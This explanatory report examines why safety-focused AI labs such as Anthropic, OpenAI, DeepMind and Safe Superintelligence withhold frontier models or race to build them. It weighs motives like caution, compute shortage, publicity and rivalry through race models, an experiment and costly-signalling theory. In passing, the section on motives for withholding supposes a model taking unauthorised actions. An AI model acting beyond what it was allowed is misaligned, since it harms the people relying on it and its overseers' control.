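# Why safety-focused AI labs withhold models or build them first

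## The labs, their choices and the motives proposed

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. Only a handful of companies build such models, and several of them give safety as a main reason for existing. These companies still compete to build the most powerful systems they can, and occasionally one finishes a system and withholds it from the public. The labs describe both choices as caution. They argue that a dangerous model should stay inside the company and that careful developers should lead the field. Critics suspect that the labs want publicity, lack computing capacity, want to block rivals or hope to shape regulation.

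In April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the general public. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Yet *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a more powerful model in January 2027. A company could make both choices out of a desire for money or out of fear of the technology, since withholding a model can be profitable and some people who fear AI believe they have to build it to make it safe.

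### Four labs and their owners

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. A nonprofit foundation controls the corporation. OpenAI's investors include Microsoft, SoftBank and Nvidia (Asianet Newsable, *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*). According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI is reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may list its shares in 2027, and one source told Reuters that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI's chief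 executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, along with shared safety standards.

A group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic, too, is a public benefit corporation. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But a single special share gives them 50.1% of the vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn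 valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The same article puts the stakes of Amazon and Google at more than $100 billion each.

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is wholly owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and funded by Alphabet's other businesses. It says its purpose is to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) notes with some sarcasm that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was among the executives who endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow frontier AI development.

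The smallest of the four is Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 to build an AI that is more capable than any human and, above all, safe. In July 2026 it still had no product and had given no public demonstration, yet it was worth about $32 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia and Alphabet. Alphabet owns one of the four labs outright and has money in two of its competitors, which makes it harder to see the labs simply as rivals trying to shut each other out.

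### Where a lab can hold back

Pretraining can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, as Amodei explained in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by having people score its outputs so that it learns which ones they prefer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that post-training accounts for a growing share of capability gains. Developers then test the model internally, often with checks by outside groups, before releasing it.

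A lab's staff can use a model well before any customer does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and presents this as evidence that AI already speeds up AI development. A model that earns nothing from customers may therefore still help the lab build the next one.

A lab can hold back at five points, and it may show restraint at one but not at the others.

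A lab can hold back a model as early as the training stage. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and reassigned more than 100 technical employees to security, monitoring and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions). Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. According to Rojas, he also disclosed in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

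A lab can also limit how its own staff use a finished model. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. It will also voluntarily wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on better models. Amodei, its chief executive, wants a much stricter rule for the whole industry and recommends that legislators require a wait of more than 60 days.

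Most of the public argument concerns outsiders' access to models. Restricted access means offering a finished model only to chosen users, or offering everyone else a version with some abilities blocked. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from smaller to larger versions or from few users to many. A lab can also sell a model widely with extra protections. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Anthropic tied its 2026 release pause to its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous uses, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models.

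A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and whoever has them can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and answer customers' requests over the internet. They can then cut off a customer by closing the account, which would not work if thousands of people had copies of the weights. Theft would have much the same result as publication, and Anthropic is using part of its six weeks to build computing systems that guard its weights better, according to Scripps News.

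Finally, a lab decides how much to publish about a model. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Safe Superintelligence keeps nearly all its research secret.

In Amodei's account, the six weeks apply to training a model that does not exist yet, and the release pause was a separate decision that depended on the classifiers. News coverage easily confuses the two. Johnson, for example, reported the six weeks as a postponement of a finished model's release. Neither decision took anything off the market, and Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before the essay appeared.

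### Motives for withholding a model

The labs most often say they want to prevent harm. That harm might come from users who use a model for hacking or weapons, or from the model itself if it takes unauthorised actions.

A lab might also withhold a model because it is short of compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run models. Every answer uses compute, and larger models generally use more per answer, so a lab without enough chips might limit a model to a few customers and present the limit as a precaution. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's account of its filing. That sum indicates how much a lab's plans depend on the supply of chips, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has withheld any particular model because it lacked them.

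The motive critics favour most is publicity. Calling a product too dangerous to sell attracts attention that would be hard to get through advertising. Trent writes that existential risk already serves as Anthropic's marketing department. He also claims that talk of slowing frontier AI development works as a barrier against competitors.

That charge covers two separate motives. The first is to prevent copying. A competitor that can query a model can train its own model on the outputs to copy the original's abilities, a technique called distillation, so a lab may want to keep the outputs out of reach. The second is to deny rivals the use of the model, since a competitor could use it to write code and run experiments without trying to copy it. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* relays an Axios report that both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than the ones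 they sell. A lab that reserves its best model for its own researchers may pull ahead of rivals that would otherwise have bought access.

A lab may also hold a model back because officials ask it to or because its lawyers worry about liability, which can lead to the same decision as concern for victims. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said the civil and criminal liabilities would be "incredible" if AI models caused damage.

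### Motives for building first

The reason most closely associated with Anthropic is influence over other labs' safety practices. Its "race to the top" is the claim that a careful lab that succeeds pushes its rivals to adopt its safety practices. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the company held an early form of this view in 2023, arguing that leading on safety required building advanced models, not just theory and white papers.

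The fear that a worse developer will win the race is a separate motive, since it would apply even if no rival ever imitated the careful lab. In its policy on scaling up models safely, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Amodei makes a geopolitical version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

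Profit is one proposed motive. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at the offer price its founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion. Another is prestige, the credit for achieving something first, which a lab can earn without selling anything. For example, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

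A desire for power, meaning a say in how AI and the society around it develop, is hard to distinguish from a desire to influence safety. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a safety-minded leader who hopes his company's size will let him steer the industry, while others think he wants to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out the competition. Both groups describe largely the same conduct but disagree about why he wants influence.

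### Motive, effect and justification

A motive is an aim that leads people to make a decision. A stated justification is the reason they give for it in public, and an effect is any result of the decision, intended or not. People arguing about AI labs often confuse the three.

Amodei justified the training delay by saying that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety", and he said that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic's stock gained 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. The rise does not show that Anthropic delayed the training in order to lift its shares. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may reward caution that a company adopted for its own sake. Establishing that motive would require evidence that the executives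 expected the rise and that it influenced their decision. Amodei's justification does not establish the motive either. Six weeks of extra security work can make a model safer whatever led the company to schedule it, so his statement could be accurate and still leave out the deciding motive.

Benefits to the lab are easy to find. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports that Amodei himself has pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's costly decisions. Mowshowitz does not regard any of those decisions as a nefarious scheme, though he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did.

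His verdict allows for mixed motives, which are probably normal. *El dilema de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that in February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help someone create biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, and after almost a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, so Anthropic released it slightly late. In this case Anthropic accepted a short delay for safety despite commercial pressure to release. Motives are harder to separate when they favor the same decision. If a lab fears misuse of a model and also lacks the chips to serve it widely, and either reason alone would keep the model off the market,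 it makes little sense to ask which was the real one.

People within the same company can also have different motives. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees thought the problems with the newest models could be fixed, others wanted to stop training new models altogether, and several feared that their executives would put commercial growth ahead of safety. Investors have their own aims, and some of Safe Superintelligence's backers are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. A researcher may therefore recommend holding a model back for one reason, and an executive may approve the recommendation for another.

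A lab's motives can change over time, though a change in conduct does not always mean that they have. An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The current version drops that approach on the ground that the total risk from all developers matters most. Critics can read this as the company putting commercial interests ahead of caution, while the company presents it as the same concern applied to a field with more competitors. The stock market listing has changed the incentives again. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, but many of the employees who weigh the risks of a release now hold shares with a daily market price. Those who are not founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading.

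## What race models and experiments predict

A developer can sincerely fear advanced AI and still build it if it expects others to build it anyway. Whether that reasoning holds depends on how rivals respond, which researchers have studied with simplified models of a race. These models rest on assumed numbers, so they can't be used to determine a particular company's motives, but they do help identify choices that a careful lab would make and a purely commercial one would not.

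### A race between teams that all fear disaster

The usual starting point is a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they all expect to transform the world. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum, that represents its skill. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The risk therefore depends only on the winner's precautions, however careful the other teams are.

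A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Every team in the model would lose everything in a disaster, but teams still cut precautions. The reason is easiest to see when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by a capability gap Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of building a safe AI. If a safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to the other team, the second team can expect about *s* − Δ from overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* from staying behind. Overtaking is the better choice when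 *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to Δ/*e* to stay ahead, unless its lead is so large that it can take full precautions and still win.

In a hypothetical race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes 40% of full precautions and runs a 60% risk of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.25 raises precautions to 80% and cuts the risk to 20%.

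Extra teams increase the danger because the gap between the best two tends to shrink as the field grows, which leaves the leader less room for caution. The effect is strongest when the teams have similar skills, since precautions then decide who wins. *Racing to the precipice* also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has to pick one safety level for every case, while a team that knows a rival is just behind can see that a small cut in safety will win the race. Solving the model for two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1 gives a 50% risk of disaster under ignorance and 67% under full knowledge.

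A lab that doesn't dislike its rivals may still put a low value on their success, even if their systems work safely, because it believes that only it can be trusted with powerful AI or that an authoritarian state must not build it first. This also counts as enmity, and when labs on both sides think this way, they race as hard as labs that simply want to beat each other.

### Why competition lowers spending on safety

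Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, applied the idea to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Their definition of responsible development includes testing systems before release and being willing to delay or abandon a project that is not safe enough. This takes time and money that a company could use to move faster.

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators penalize companies for carelessness. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A large enough accident could also cost more than the company or its insurer can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is less of a deterrent.

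Competition further weakens the incentive to spend on safety. A company keeps spending on safety until the next dollar would bring a better return elsewhere. If first place is worth more than second, having rivals raises the return on speed, so the company stops spending on safety sooner. A company that cuts its safety work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. If they all cut safety work, each ends up in about the same place as before, but with a more dangerous system. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulation and liability stop them from cutting safety as far.

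The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, in order to examine a kind of worst case. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

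One of their footnotes describes the position a safety-minded lab might fear most. Competition could push standards so low that the winning lab considers its own system worse than no system. The lab would still release it if it thought a rival's release would leave the lab worse off. A lab in this position could truthfully say that nobody should build such a system, even while building one itself.

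### When a careful lab's entry lowers risk

Suppose a careful lab is deciding whether to join a race that will go ahead without it. If it stays out, the risk of disaster is p₂. If it joins, it leads with probability q, and the risk is then p₁. Otherwise a rival leads and the risk is still p₂. Its arrival also makes everyone hurry, which adds d. The total risk with the careful lab in the race is:

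q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂ + d

This is lower than p₂ only if d is less than q(p₂ − p₁).

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% if another lab leads (p₂ = 0.20) and 10% if the safety-focused lab leads (p₁ = 0.10), and that the safety-focused lab would have a 30% chance of leading if it entered (q = 0.3). Its entry would lower the risk from 20% to 17%, before counting the risk added by faster competition (d). Entry therefore reduces the overall risk only if d is less than three percentage points. If the lab had a 10% chance of leading, d would have to be less than one point.

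A lab can raise q by spending more and moving faster, but this probably raises d too. The lab also has to estimate p₁ itself, and founders who overrate their own caution will overestimate the benefit. If the true value of p₁ were 0.18, the limit would fall to 0.006. Anthropic's "race to the top" idea implies a further benefit, that p₂ falls once rivals copy the careful lab. If copying lowered p₂ from 0.20 to 0.18, the limit would rise to 0.044.

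A lab that wants only money joins the race if q times the value of winning exceeds the cost of competing. If winning is worth $100 billion and competing costs $10 billion, its expected winnings at q = 0.3 are $30 billion, so it joins. It ignores the risk to other people, though it might consider the chance of a disaster that destroys its own profits.

This lab would join whether d was 0.01 or 0.05, while a careful lab with accurate estimates would join at 0.01 but not at 0.05. But no outsider can measure d, and probably no insider can either. A careful lab that guesses 0.01 when d is actually 0.05 would also join, and would do harm despite meaning well. We should expect both kinds of founder to start frontier labs, so starting one is very weak evidence of motive.

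### When rivals can slow down together

A lab that has joined the race still has to decide how fast to go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

In the model, each of the two firms can move at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's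 capability at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy alone. Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait. When safety has fallen too far behind, firms would lose too much by waiting, so they race on even under the pacing strategy.

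The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between the two values, both are equilibria.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and puts the effective hazard of 0.9 in the middle range. By their formulas, firms that start level at the threshold each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace forever and about 0.345 if both race forever, so both would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then starts racing again, gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout. A firm that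 expects its rival to race therefore can't reach the better outcome by slowing down alone.

Two firms with the same aims and facing the same danger may therefore race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. A lab may race even though it believes in the danger, or slow down only for its shareholders' sake, because a disaster would end its profits too. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the losses to society, so sincere concern still makes some difference. The two firms in their model are alike, though, and a careful lab facing a careless one is a harder case.

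Secrecy matters here because labs use models internally before they release them. When Fudenberg and Koh let each firm in their model hide its progress until deployment, pacing became harder to sustain. A firm can race in secret before deployment and build a lead that its rival discovers too late to undo. In part of the middle range, pacing collapses if this delay in discovery exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

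This looks like the opposite of the 2013 finding that information raises the danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut them. In the newer model, firms keep watching each other and are deterred from sprinting because their rivals can respond by speeding up too. Real labs revise their plans often, so the newer model fits them better in this respect, provided that they can detect a rival's sprint in time.

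In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. This doesn't account for Anthropic's argument that safety research needs advanced models. If Anthropic is right, a lab that slows down may also slow the safety progress that makes pacing attractive.

### One lab's restraint against a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one lab could achieve by holding back alone. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stood to gain. If none occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

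Slowing down gives safety research time to accumulate, so in the baseline case it lowers the total hazard, which is the danger summed over the whole period. In Gan's analysis, labs under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, will accept one more month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab will accept it only if the reduction is at least about 0.083, or 33 times as large.

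The value of better odds of winning the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083 and most of the difference from the common rule. A common rule removes this part because someone wins the prize even if all the labs slow down together. Another 0.005 arises because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The remaining 0.0025 comes from impatience for later profits and is the same under the common rule.

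In the baseline case, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule cuts the research share to 0.06%, stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. Gan then holds one lab back and lets the other two respond:

| Research share of the lab or labs holding back | Rivals' share if one lab holds back | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three hold back |
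|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one lab almost stops, the risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under the common rule. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed does little unless it binds every lab.

An 18-point fall in the risk of catastrophe is still substantial, and a lab that cared only about safety might well give up the prize for it. The three labs in the model are equally careful, so if one drops back, the lead does not pass to a less careful lab. To justify staying at the front on these numbers, a lab would have to claim that its rivals are more dangerous than it is. That argument again depends on the gap between p₁ and p₂.

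The figures also weaken the case for entering the race. In the same model, the risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five, so the third lab adds 22 points. If that lab led a third of the time and was perfectly safe whenever it led, then by the entry condition it would offset only about 18 points. The calculation is crude, since a safer lab would change how the others behaved, but it suggests that the added risk from extra competition could outweigh even a large advantage in safety.

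In this model, a race to the top in safety work alone lowers the risk, but much less than it would if labs also followed a common rule on speed. If every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

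All these numbers depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Gan also set the importance of a head start at the level that makes labs in the model choose a 50% research share, so the model is not evidence that labs race at that share. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, or the race is shorter than about 13 months, no value for the head start makes labs in the model choose a 50% share.

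The rivals' response is also uncertain. In the baseline, a small act of restraint by one lab leaves the others' speed roughly unchanged, but if the prize were smaller, they would speed up. The labs also choose their research share once and keep it, so they cannot observe and respond to each other as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. This rules out the conditional restraint that makes pacing possible in that model, and may understate how much a single lab's example would influence the others.

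### How people behave in an experimental race

These results all describe what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company competing with one other company for technological supremacy.

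In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

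Unsafe choices put only players who won or tied at risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A player who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum chance of a setback, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. Fernández Domingos and Han first ran the game with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, then added a version with a maximum of 10% after seeing players' early behaviour.

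The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 56.4% and 55.8% of the time, respectively, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is practically nothing. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their play either. At a maximum risk of 10%, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This differed from each of the other versions by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

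Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time when the risk was 90%. This is surprising because, in a simplified version of the game with four possible strategies, the only equilibrium at that level of risk is to begin with Safe and then copy the other player. Two people who did this would never choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In their main regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, depending on the other variables included. The association was weaker in their preregistered analysis, which gave each pair of players its own baseline, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). One possible reason is that some pairs were more aggressive than others from the start.

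The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one full regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out a player's first move. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because Unsafe choices had put them ahead. The experiment gives reasonable support to the idea that people match a rival's risks, but little to the idea that falling behind makes people take more risks.

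The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe development. Every participant competed with a rival for the same prize, so there was no comparison group without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the associations between one round and the next are not causal estimates.

These games differ considerably from the situation of a company. The participants were individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5, without a board, regulators or a reputation to protect. They could see their opponent's progress after every round, whereas labs cannot see their rivals' progress on unreleased models. Most importantly for the question of motive, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so participants who cared about other people's safety had no way to act on that concern.

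## How a lab's motives can be tested

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, at least three explanations fitted what outsiders could see. The company's own was caution. *The Deferral Trap*, by CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, recounts that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at hacking. The company published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and risks, and gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before less responsible developers had a similar model.

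A shortage of compute would also explain the decision. In the same month, according to Fortune (2026), some users saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, listed as unavailable on the $20-a-month plan on the company's pricing page. Anthropic's head of growth called this a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and said usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans. The test may be a sign of such a shortage, but it concerned Claude Code, not Mythos, and companies also experiment with prices when they have plenty of capacity.

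A desire for publicity could also explain the postponement. An April article from TPI Media Group described both alarm and scepticism about the delay, and noted that awe at Anthropic's technology was good for business and would make the company more attractive if it went public. Anthropic went public seven months later.

A cautious lab, a lab short of chips and a lab seeking attention could all have withheld the same model. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know what the lab gave up by withholding it, or how the lab behaved once circumstances changed.

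### When a cost reveals intent

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because someone without that intent would lose too much by doing it. The idea comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can recognise productive applicants when they cannot observe productivity before hiring. They can observe education, but that helps only if productive applicants get more of it.

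In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches the threshold ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the basic wage of 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than the basic wage if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. At 0.8 everyone would study, and at 2.5 nobody would, so in either case the employer could not use education to tell the groups apart.

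Education sorts the groups only because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost both the same, everyone would make the same choice, however high the cost. Spence counts time and psychological strain as costs, along with money. Similarly, AI lab founders who dread a catastrophe would find it painful to release a dangerous model, so they give up less by withholding it than founders without that dread.

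*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states the general condition: the act must bring a net gain to one type of actor and a net loss to the other. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) gives the boundary, which is that the signal must cost an imitator at least as much as the imitator would gain by passing for the real thing. Let *B* be the benefit to a lab of a reputation for caution. Withholding a model separates sincere labs from insincere ones if:

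net cost to a sincere lab < *B* < cost to an insincere lab

A sincere lab's net cost of withholding a model is the sales it loses minus the value it places on the harm it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model costs $3 billion in sales and that a reputation for caution is worth $2 billion. An insincere lab would lose $1 billion overall by withholding the model, so it releases it. A sincere lab that values the prevented harm at $1.5 billion has a net cost of $1.5 billion, so with the gain in reputation it comes out $0.5 billion ahead by withholding. If it valued the prevented harm at $4 billion, it would withhold the model even if nobody found out.

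Suppose both labs have only enough chips to sell $1 billion of access. The insincere lab now gains $1 billion by withholding the model, so both labs withhold it. The sincere lab cares as much as before, but outsiders can no longer tell the two apart.

A sacrifice may reveal a different trait from the one observers are looking for. Spence notes that a characteristic can be informative for one kind of job but not another, because the sacrifice it requires may be related to one ability and not to others. Withholding a model is easier for a rich lab than for a poor one. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, according to the Associated Press, so it can bear three months of lost sales better than a lab about to run out of money, whatever either believes about the danger.

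Labs differ from the job applicants in Spence's model in two ways. Spence's employers eventually see how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs, but outsiders have no reliable way to learn later why a lab withheld a model. His applicants are also in the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas labs release models repeatedly. An insincere lab might therefore accept a loss on one model in order to be trusted with later ones, but repeated releases also give customers and governments more chances to detect its insincerity.

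Publishing a statement of principles costs a lab much less than giving up sales. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that an AI developer's adoption of ethical principles can be part of several signalling games at once and still be useless for predicting how the company will behave. The paper recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true. If a signal could be faked, requiring a sacrifice to send it can make it more reliable, provided that honest developers can still make that sacrifice.

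### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies costly signalling to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. That definition fits a broken promise better than money already spent, which is gone whether or not the sender backs down. The report covers both, using four kinds of cost that Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) set out for disputes between countries. Quek derived them by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what happens next.

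| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | Examples in AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Nothing: the money is gone either way | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often in several payments | Nothing, as long as the sender keeps paying | Continued verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
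| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can offset them later through its own actions | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

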